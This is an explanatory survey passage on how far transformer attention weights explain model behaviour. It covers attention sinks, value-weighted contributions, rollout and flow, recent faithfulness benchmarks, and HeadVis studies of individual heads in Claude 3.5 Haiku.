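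The proof for a model with a single attention layer works by contradiction. Suppose the model gives a noticeable share of its weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. The transformed values of those tokens must then be close to zero to keep the output close to zero. But at the trigger, the model must compute the average from these same values, which is impossible if they are close to zero. The model must therefore give almost all its weight to the marker whenever it should output zero. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights add up to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the marker at positions where the output should be zero.

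Some heads in real models do something similar. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open Google model. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

The sink is usually the first token, partly because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it and prevents its own vector from depending on the rest of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first token as a natural anchor for this reason.

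Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how Llama and Qwen models turn the first token into a sink. An early feed-forward block makes a few numbers in the token's vector extremely large. Before each attention block, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which leaves little of the first token's vector except those few numbers. The resulting key is almost the same whatever the first token is, and in heads with a sink, the queries line up with it. More than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these extreme numbers when placed first.

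Attention sinks do not require the extreme numbers, though. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an additional rescaling step after each block, the largest number fell from 3,818 to 520. The sink ratio, the share of heads with a strong sink, hardly changed (44.7% instead of 46.0%).

### What sinks are for

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent too much mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, so in a deep model with a long text, the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. They changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much more widely when they removed the beginning marker. They also found that small models trained on 128 tokens at a time had practically no sinks, and that sinks became more common as the training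 texts grew longer.

Sun and colleagues propose that sinks let a head concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant text that does not help. In their models, raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When they trained a model to predict only tokens between positions 2,048 and 4,096, the ratio fell to 1.2%. This is a difficulty for the mixing account, under which we would expect strong sinks in a model trained only on long contexts. However, Barbero and colleagues used much smaller models and less training data, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

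Both accounts treat a sink as a way to reduce a head's output, and experiments with gates support this. A gate is a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 on a head's output, and it can depend on the text. When Qiu and colleagues added gates, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, gates that depended on the current internal state cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%, while gates with the same setting for every text only cut it to 42.2%. Models seem to stop using sinks when they have a more direct way to reduce a head's output. The gated models of Qiu and colleagues also performed better than ungated models on texts longer than those they were trained on, which counts against the view of Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts.

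A model that has learned to use the first token as a sink can predict much worse without it, even if its heads copy very little from that token. Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning marker from the input of one small model that had always seen it first in training, and the prediction error (the loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The attention weight that the marker normally receives must then go to other tokens, so heads that would have added almost nothing copy information the model did not need.

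Heads sometimes copy a nonzero vector from the sink. Su and colleagues describe studies in which a head adds nearly the same vector from the sink at every position, whatever the text, so the sink works like a built-in constant. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent arguments that, in models that process both images and text, the sink carries information about the whole input. In diffusion language models, sinks can move from one step to the next (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026).

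### Multiplying weights by value sizes

Small values matter for other tokens too. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head as

output = α₁*f*(x₁) + α₂*f*(x₂) + … + αₙ*f*(xₙ)

where α₁ to αₙ are the attention weights and *f*(x) is the vector at a position after the value and output matrices have transformed it. They proposed measuring each position's contribution by the length of α*f*(x), which is the weight times the length of the transformed value.

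In the earlier example, the head at "slept" had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the transformed values have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 5.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| slept | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| The | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

The ranking is now reversed. "The" has the smallest weight but contributes more than six times as much as "cat". These lengths are invented. In a trained model, a common word in first position would more likely have a short value than a long one.

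Kobayashi and colleagues measured real lengths in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the head where the lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, but in an average head the standard deviation was 22% of the mean. The correction is therefore modest for most tokens, but large for some of those that receive the most weight. BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but these tokens generally contributed little.

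Attention weights and value lengths partly cancel out. For the separator token, their rank correlation was −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight tended to have shorter values for it. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens each input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for all other tokens. This fits Clark and colleagues' earlier finding that changing the weights on the separator barely affected BERT's predictions.

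Rarer words also had longer transformed values. The rank correlation between rarity and length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words through their values, which a map of the weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared weights and contributions in a system that translates German into English. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest attention weight or the largest contribution, and compared these pairs with word pairs matched by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weights and 25.0% using the contributions. The contributions did better than fast_align, a standard program for matching words (28.4%), but worse than GIZA++, another such program (21.0%). The result makes the correction more credible, though agreement with human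 word pairs is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A contribution's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. If the vectors from "slept" and "The" in the table pointed in opposite directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length 0.21. Even a long vector has little effect if later layers don't use its direction. This may be one reason accounting for value sizes only modestly improved the match between attention and influence in the study by Maiorca and colleagues.

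### Mixing across layers

From the second layer on, a position also holds information from other tokens, as the example of induction heads showed. By layer 10, the information at "cat" may be mostly about other words.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this in a small transformer with six layers of eight heads and no causal mask. They trained it to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", the model must use "key" and ignore "cabinets". It gathers the evidence at an extra token and predicts from that token's vector after the last layer.

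The researchers measured how much each word mattered by replacing the words one at a time with a token for an unknown word and recording how the probability of the right answer changed. They compared these changes with the weights from the additional token, averaged over heads. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four, and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform. If every position already contains information about "key" by then, it makes little difference which position the head attends to.

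### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing the weights back to the original words. Both start from the average map of each layer, *W*, and allow for the fact that a position keeps what it already had in its residual stream. They represent this with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

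**Attention rollout** multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

rollout = *A*_L × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁

Information can reach a position in the top layer along many paths. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share that arrives by that path, and matrix multiplication adds up the shares from all paths.

As an example, take a text with only two tokens, "cat" and "slept", and a model with two layers. The causal mask makes "cat" attend only to itself. In layer 1, "slept" gives 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to itself, and in layer 2 it gives 0.2 to "cat" and 0.8 to itself. With a semicolon between the rows, the two matrices are

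*W*₁ = [1, 0; 0.8, 0.2] and *W*₂ = [1, 0; 0.2, 0.8]

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

*A*₁ = [1, 0; 0.4, 0.6] and *A*₂ = [1, 0; 0.1, 0.9]

and the rollout is

*A*₂ × *A*₁ = [1, 0; 0.46, 0.54]

The share of "cat" in the final vector at "slept" is 0.46. Of this, 0.1 × 1 comes from the direct path in layer 2, and 0.9 × 0.4 comes from the vector at "slept", which already had a 0.4 share of "cat" after layer 1. The map of layer 2 alone shows a weight of only 0.2 on "cat".

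The result depends heavily on the factor of 0.5. Without the identity matrix, the share of "cat" would be 0.84. The equal split is a simplification, because how much a layer changes a position in a real model depends on the sizes of the vectors involved.

**Attention flow** uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. The flow is the most that could pass from a position in the top layer to an input word without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "slept" can reach "cat" by two paths, one with capacities 0.1 and 1 and the other with capacities 0.9 and 0.4. The paths share no pipes, so the flow is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The flow to "slept" is 0.6, and the two values need not add up to 1. When paths share a pipe, one cannot simply add them, and the flow becomes slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate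 that computing time can grow with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

In the last layer of their model, scores from both methods correlated at about 0.7 with the effect of blanking out words. Rollout has done much worse on autoregressive models, for instance in tests on Llama 3.1 (Lan, Xu and colleagues, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, 2025).

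### What rollout leaves out

Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with a causal mask, both rollout and attention flow would be biased towards early tokens, just as column totals are. Attention sinks make this bias extreme. Suppose every later position gives the first token 46.7% of its weight in each layer, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured. Rollout halves this to 23.35%, so the share that comes from all other tokens shrinks by a factor of 0.7665 per layer. After 32 layers, only 0.02% is left for the rest of the text, and rollout would attribute nearly the entire output to the first token, a marker with no meaning.

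Rollout also uses only the attention weights, so it treats a value close to zero like any other. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) partly corrects this by multiplying each token's rollout share by the size of its transformed value. HETA combines the result with two other measures of influence, so its success does not show how much this correction helps by itself.

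The matrices do not include the feed-forward blocks, which transform the vector at each position and can strengthen or erase information that attention has brought there. These changes can be drastic. In Llama and Qwen models, the extreme numbers in the first token's vector come mainly from these blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the matrices pass on, not for what happens to the model's internal states.

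Finally, a head can raise or lower a token's probability, but the numbers in a rollout are never negative. If one head copies information from "cat" that favours "soundly" as the next word and another copies information that counts against it, rollout adds the two shares together. Rollout also produces the same map whichever output one wants to explain, so after "The cat slept" the map is identical for "soundly" and "badly". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out this limitation for image classifiers.

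## Tests of attention as explanation in generative models

Sinks, small values and mixing are reasons to expect attention weights to mislead. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often this happens in models that write text. Some changed the attention weights and checked whether the output changed. Others used the weights to rank the input words, then removed words to find out whether the highest-ranked ones mattered most. Most of the models they tested have between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

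### Shifting attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks work as relays, collecting information from the words around them that later positions then read. If they do, and if attention weights measure how much a token contributes, a model should make better use of its context when these tokens get more attention.

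To give them more, Dangal and Shakya added a bias to the scores before the softmax:

weights = softmax(scores + *B*)

where *B* is a constant δ for function tokens and 0 for all others. In the earlier example, "The", "cat" and "slept" had scores of 0, 2 and 1, and "The" had a weight of 0.09. With δ = 2, "The" scores 2 as well, and its weight rises to 0.42. Dangal and Shakya tried values of δ from 0.1 to 2 and used the same bias in every head of every layer.

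They then checked that attention had moved. At δ = 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows the effects in percentage points, where positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Layers | Runs | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 12 | 10 | none significant, at best +0.33 |
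| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2 | none significant |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 5 | average +1.6 at 10 to 30 tokens, −0.3 at 40 to 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 2 | harmful, at worst −5.03 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not cause it. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they pushed all heads in the same direction, including heads that find the previous token or continue a repeated phrase. Gains in some heads may have cancelled losses in others, so the result provides little evidence about whether the weights of one specialized head matter.

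The measurements have problems too. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that attention sinks could have absorbed the bias at longer distances. Even at five tokens, the rise is oddly small. In a single head with fixed scores, a bias of 2 would raise a function token's weight by only 16 to 24% if function tokens already held about 80% of the attention. The starting values nearly match the averages for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included other tokens and understated the shift. The effects in the table are changes in "degradation", which the paper defines only for attention weights, so it is unclear how closely they track prediction quality. The worst harm in Llama 3.2 3B came with the weakest bias, δ = 0.1, and from only two runs, so it could easily be noise.

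In another experiment, they inserted commas between neighbouring content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They attribute the contrast with the bias experiment to what the tokens contain, since a new comma adds a position where the model can gather information, whereas the bias only increases attention to existing positions. This fits the distinction between where a head attends and what it copies. But they also inserted the random words at random positions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

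### Retrieval over longer distances

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models retrieve facts less well when average attention declines more steeply with distance. They ran 200 trials at each distance. Each text contained four similar sentences about people with invented names, separated by filler. The model then saw a cue for one of the facts, and a trial counted as correct if it ranked the right name above the other three. Random ranking would succeed in 25% of trials.

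The table compares the results with the decline in average attention relative to the attention at five tokens. The researchers measured this decline separately on Wikipedia articles.

| Distance in tokens | GPT-2, attention lost | GPT-2, correct | Llama 3.2 1B, attention lost | Llama 3.2 1B, correct | OPT-1.3B, attention lost | OPT-1.3B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.8% | 14.5% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 36.0% |
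| 50 | 89.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 44.0% | 78.8% | 67.0% |
| 80 | 91.8% | 10.0% | 89.7% | 58.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |

GPT-2 failed at the task, so its results are not evidence either way on whether attention predicts retrieval. OPT loses less attention with distance than Llama and also retrieves more facts, as one would expect if attention did matter. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless consider the gap between the two models their best evidence that attention does not predict retrieval.

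The trend within each model is better evidence for their conclusion. From 10 to 80 tokens, average attention fell sharply in both OPT and Llama, yet both retrieved more facts. The distance between the facts also changed, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Still, a low average weight at long range did not prevent retrieval. A few heads may have attended to the right name while most others attended elsewhere, which would barely show in an average over all heads.

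### Comparing explanations with random choices

Deleting words from a text usually changes a model's output, whichever words one deletes, so a test of an explanation needs to compare deleting the words it identifies as important with deleting random words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built a benchmark on this idea and used it to test attention and gradients in seven language models.

For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

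retention = (score with kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

A model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for no text. If the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone score 0.72, the retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The researchers then calculated retention for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the explanation has higher retention than 46 of these sets, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

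The table gives average win rates in percent, with attention first and gradients second. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in AG News it identifies the topic of a news item. The attention scores are averages over all heads and layers.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
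|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
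| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

Attention beat gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations. Its win rate averaged 64%, compared with 55% for gradients, and fell below 50% in only four combinations. These results are better than attention's reputation since 2019 would suggest. But 64% is still modest, because about a third of the random selections did at least as well. Basu and Chakraborty set a low threshold by calling anything above 60% "faithful".

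The results vary a lot by model and task, and even with small changes in the set-up, so no single number in the table deserves much trust. Attention did very well on long reviews with Qwen but hardly better than chance on news topics with Mistral. Depending on how GPT-2's instructions were worded, attention's win rate on SST-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. With the standard wording, GPT-2 classified only 52% of these sentences correctly, so many of the explanations were for answers close to guesses. For GPT-2 on French reviews with 20% of the tokens kept, the paper reports an attention win rate of 15.8% in its main results and 49.0% in a separate test.

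### Deleting words or replacing them

Deleting tokens leaves strings like "gorgeous seductive", which are unlike the model's training texts, so the model may react more to the strange input than to the missing words. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the attention tests with a second method, replacing the removed tokens with tokens from other texts. They blocked replacements that would give away the answer, but missed a few. In the example, the model might then read "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61. The retention falls to 0.39, and the same explanation has a win rate of 68% instead of 92%.

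Averaged over all 28 combinations, attention's win rate barely changed with the choice of method, from 64% to 62%, but some individual results changed a lot. With Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate dropped from 86.4% to 42.6% on e-SNLI and rose from 71.3% to 91.8% on IMDB. For Qwen on e-SNLI, the two methods gave almost the same win rate (77.3% and 77.5%). Such agreement is much more convincing than a high score from deletion alone.

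Basu and Chakraborty also compared the explanations with human judgement, using e-SNLI, where people had marked the words that justify each answer. For three models, they measured how much each explanation overlapped with the marked words, and found almost no correlation between overlap and win rate (between −0.04 and 0.04 for both attention and gradients). Each test used around 350 to 490 texts, so they could have missed a weak correlation, and they tested only one dataset. On this evidence, though, explanations that highlight the words a person would choose are no more likely to be faithful than other explanations.

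### Gradients as a yardstick

Jain and Wallace had judged attention by its agreement with gradients. Neely and colleagues objected to this method, and the ICE results support their objection. In the table above, gradients did worse than random choices in 14 of 28 combinations. Basu and Chakraborty examined four short reviews that Llama 3.1 8B had classified. The gradient picked out the word "a" in three of them, including the one with "gorgeous, witty, seductive", and "uses" in the fourth. All four explanations did worse than every random set. An attention map that highlighted the adjectives in these reviews would have been right to differ from the gradient.

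Researchers therefore need to check gradients on the same language model and task before using them to judge attention. This requirement does not undo the case against attention in the older classifiers, because gradients had passed Serrano and Smith's removal test there. Gradients seem to have become less reliable as the models changed. In a deep network, a word's gradient can be close to zero even when deleting the word would change the output a great deal.

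### Attention rollout and measured effects

A better test is to intervene on a token and measure the effect. Pramanik and colleagues did this with activation patching in their work on HETA. For the tokens that a method ranked highest, they replaced the contributions to the residual stream with values from a reference run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They ran this test on 2,000 texts with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

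The table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with the measured effects. The last column is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked tokens that had almost no effect.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-J | Correlation, Llama 3.1 70B | Top tokens without effect, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 12% |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 | 21% |
| HETA without attention | 0.53 | 0.51 | 27% |
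| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 | 30% |
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 | 35% |

Rollout did better than gradients here, and most of the ten tokens it ranked highest had some effect. A correlation of almost 0.5 is respectable for such a simple method, but far too low to trust the ranking of a particular word.

HETA calculates a token's importance as

importance = gate × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information loss)

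The gate is the token's rollout share, corrected for the size of its value vector. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes around the token, which helps where the gradient is close to zero. Information loss is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. Because masking is an intervention, this last term favors HETA in a test that compares rankings with the effects of interventions. Attention still contributes a lot, since removing the gate lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.53 in GPT-J. Attention appears more useful for narrowing down which tokens could matter than for determining on its own which ones do.

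Causal tracing's score of only 0.62 in the table is puzzling, because it also ranks tokens by intervening on them. The measured effect of a token evidently depends on how one intervenes, so no single set of effects can be treated as the truth.

### How a flawed measure favours some explanations

Pramanik and colleagues report much larger advantages for HETA on other measures. On Soft-NC, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J on a dataset of long-range word relations, while rollout scored 0.41 and no other method scored above 2.05. Soft-NC and its counterpart Soft-NS blank out words at random, using each word's importance score to set its chance of being kept or removed, instead of deleting a fixed number of words.

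Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these measures. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps more of the text in one test and removes more of it in the other, which improves its results in both. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, raw attention scores kept an average of 17 words and random scores kept 80. The random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, higher than most real methods, including raw attention (0.052) and the standard gradient methods (0.086 to 0.089). HETA's lead on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

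Another HETA measure is supposed to show how much importance falls on the relevant half of a text. By the paper's definition it cannot exceed 1, but the reported scores go up to 5.1. In an ordinary deletion test, the methods differed little. Rollout scored 0.53, a gradient method 0.52 and HETA 0.60 on a measure of how quickly the model loses confidence as the top-ranked tokens are deleted. The patching results are therefore the more useful part of the comparison.

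### Following the strongest head through the layers

Lan and colleagues proposed a simpler method than rollout, MACS, which ignores indirect paths and considers only the weights from the position that is about to produce the next token. In each layer, MACS takes the largest weight that any head gives to an input token. It then moves this weight towards 1, so that a single zero cannot wipe out the token's score, and multiplies the results across layers:

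score = (0.8*m*₁ + 0.2) × (0.8*m*₂ + 0.2) × … × (0.8*m*_L + 0.2)

where *m*₁ to *m*_L are the largest weights in each of the *L* layers. Suppose that a model has three layers and that one token gets a weight of 0.5 in each of them. Its score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Another token gets 1.0 in the first layer and 0.25 in the other two. The total weight is the same, but the score is only 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. MACS thus favours tokens that receive strong attention in every layer over tokens that receive it once.

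Lan and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. The first column of the table shows how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage, with 1 as a perfect score. For the second column, they hid up to 20% of the passage from the model's attention, starting with either the most or the least important tokens, and measured the difference in how much of the original response remained.

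| Method | Finding the answer words | Hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |

AttnLRP traces an output back through the network, using special rules for each type of layer. AtMan changes the attention scores for one token at a time and measures the effect. In the hiding test, MACS matched AttnLRP within the margin of error, and both did far better than the other methods. Rollout was barely better than chance at finding the answer.

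The second column is the better evidence. The first measures whether a method finds the answer words. Finding them shows that a ranking is plausible, but the e-SNLI results above suggest that a plausible ranking may not be faithful. The first column also reports the best result from any step of the response, and picking out that step requires already knowing the answer. Using the best step puts AtMan at a disadvantage, because it produces a single map for the whole response.

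Lan and colleagues also changed parts of MACS to see which ones mattered. Using the average over heads instead of the largest weight lowered the first score only from 0.601 to 0.570, still nearly four times as high as rollout's. Choosing the strongest head therefore explains little of the improvement over rollout. Most of it seems to come from ignoring indirect paths, where sinks and mixing cause the most distortion. Leaving out the step that moves weights towards 1 lowered the score more, to 0.546.

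In 97.68% of cases, MACS ranked the answer words best at a step before the model began to write the answer. For the question of which country Normandy is in, "France" already stood out in the passage when the model had written only "Normandy is". This early attention is not surprising, because a model has to find an answer in the text before it can copy it. It shows that the model was looking up the word at that point, but not that it had already selected it as the answer.

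### Raw weights as a cheap ranking

MACS slowed Llama from 7.46 to 5.69 tokens per second and raised its memory use from 16.1 to 18.0 gigabytes. AttnLRP slowed it to 3.49 tokens per second and needed 24.1 gigabytes. Methods that blank out each token in turn need at least one extra forward pass per token. The main argument for using attention weights, provided they are better than guessing, is that they take little extra time or memory.

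Huang and Chan tested raw attention from the last layer after correcting the flaw in the soft measures. They rescaled each method's scores so that all methods kept the same share of the words on average, and repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95%. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets, which included both classification and open-ended writing.

Keeping the words with high attention left the output closer to the original than keeping words chosen by random scores. Attention scored 0.493 in the first model and 0.461 in the second, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The standard gradient methods scored about the same as attention (0.500 to 0.505 and 0.458 to 0.467). Removing the words with high attention did about as much damage as removing random words (0.768 against 0.779 in the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the second). In the first model, this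 was due to a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, attention would have beaten random scores by 0.57 to 0.50 in the first model, but it would still have been no better than random in the second.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether the highest-ranked tokens are enough to preserve a prediction, and their ICE results support the same conclusion. Raw weights are fairly good at finding some of the words that support an output but much worse at finding all the words it depends on, probably because texts repeat information and other words can supply it when one is removed. An attention map is therefore useful as a first guess about where to look, especially in long texts, but a low weight does not show that a word played no part. Replacing a particular word in several ways and rerunning the model is a safer test of whether it mattered, and takes only a few extra forward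 passes.

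## Individual attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the tests described so far averaged over many heads or picked the strongest one in each layer, so they don't show how much a careful person can learn by studying one head's attention maps on many texts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tried this with four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, where they work. Their interactive tool, also called HeadVis, collects a head's attention weights over a large dataset and shows the texts on which the head attends most strongly. Some of the heads were fairly easy to read this way. One head sometimes attended strongly to a word that seemed irrelevant, and its maps could not show why.

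Other researchers can now do the same with open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that the website Neuronpedia offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The public code, Anthropic's *headvis*, skips the first row and column of each map when finding the largest weight, presumably because the attention sink would otherwise dominate the display.

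### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention map shows that a head gave a large weight to some position, but not what made the query and the key match. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes query-key attribution, a way to find out. It relies on features, which are directions in a model's internal state that stand for recognizable concepts, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Researchers find features by training a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. The dictionary that HeadVis uses for Haiku has 10 million entries.

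With such a dictionary, one can write the residual stream at any position as

residual stream = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + bias + error

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the active features, a₁, a₂ and so on are their strengths, the bias is a constant, and the error is whatever the dictionary failed to capture. A head's score is a product of one vector from the query position and one from the key position, so one can multiply out the two sums as in (a + b)(c + d). Each pair of features, one from either side, then contributes its own amount to the score.

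In the earlier example, "slept" scored 2 against "cat". Suppose that the features "verb" and "past tense" are active at "slept", and "noun" and "animal" at "cat". The contributions, which are made up, might look like this:

| Feature at "slept" | With "noun" at "cat" | With "animal" at "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| verb | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| past tense | 0 | −0.5 |

The four pairs add up to 3.0, and the terms with a bias or an error contribute the remaining −1.0. Here the head attends to "cat" mainly because a verb matches a noun, so it would probably attend to "dog" as well.

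Output-value attribution similarly analyzes the head's copying by splitting its output into pairs of features, one at the attended position and one that the head adds at the current position.

Kamath and colleagues tested query-key attribution on the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". Saying that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally" explains very little. The attribution showed that the attention scores came partly from features for names in general and partly from a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed only the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model suggested typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

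They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, heads in later layers start to do so. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. A single head's attention map can therefore correctly show where an answer came from even if removing that head would not change the answer.

Query-key attribution explains a position's attention score, but the position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify which of those other scores mattered.

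### An induction head that matches sounds

Luger and colleagues used an induction score to look for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The score is a head's average attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. In Haiku's early layers, induction heads mostly match identical tokens. In the middle layers, some match a word with its translation, its opposite or a related word, such as "aunt" with "uncle". Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another. The induction score misses much of this because it measures only literal repetition.

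One of these looser induction heads responds to rhyme. In a poem from the dataset, it attended most strongly from "gleam", a word that had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream". A reader who noticed the rhyme could guess the rule from the attention map alone. The attributions confirmed the guess, as the pair of features that contributed most to the attention score consisted of one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

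The copying works as in any other induction head. A feature for "this token is a line break" at the attended position becomes a feature for "say a line break" at "gleam". The head thus uses the rhyme as a cue that the line is over. Other heads help a model produce a rhyme, but this one responds to a rhyme already in the text, so its attention map is not evidence that Haiku had chosen "gleam" in advance.

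### A line-width head with three jobs

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku predicts these breaks, which requires it to keep track of the number of characters in a line although it receives only tokens. Some early heads compute the width of each line by attending from one line break to the one before. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on ordinary texts, they found that it also did two other things:

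- The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The researchers could see all three behaviours in the maps. To check that the behaviours also differ inside the head, they plotted its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In each plot, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This agreed with the maps, although such plots can mislead because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect the score. Most of the examples the researchers examined fitted one of the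 three behaviours.

The rule for years was different from what the examples suggested. When Luger and colleagues put one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits 1986 and 1987 the same way, and neither the maps nor the attributions had shown a limit. For each year, the attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed, which is equally consistent with a rule that covers all years up to 1999. An explanation based on examples can fit all of them and still fail on a new case, and here only systematic changes to the input exposed the error.

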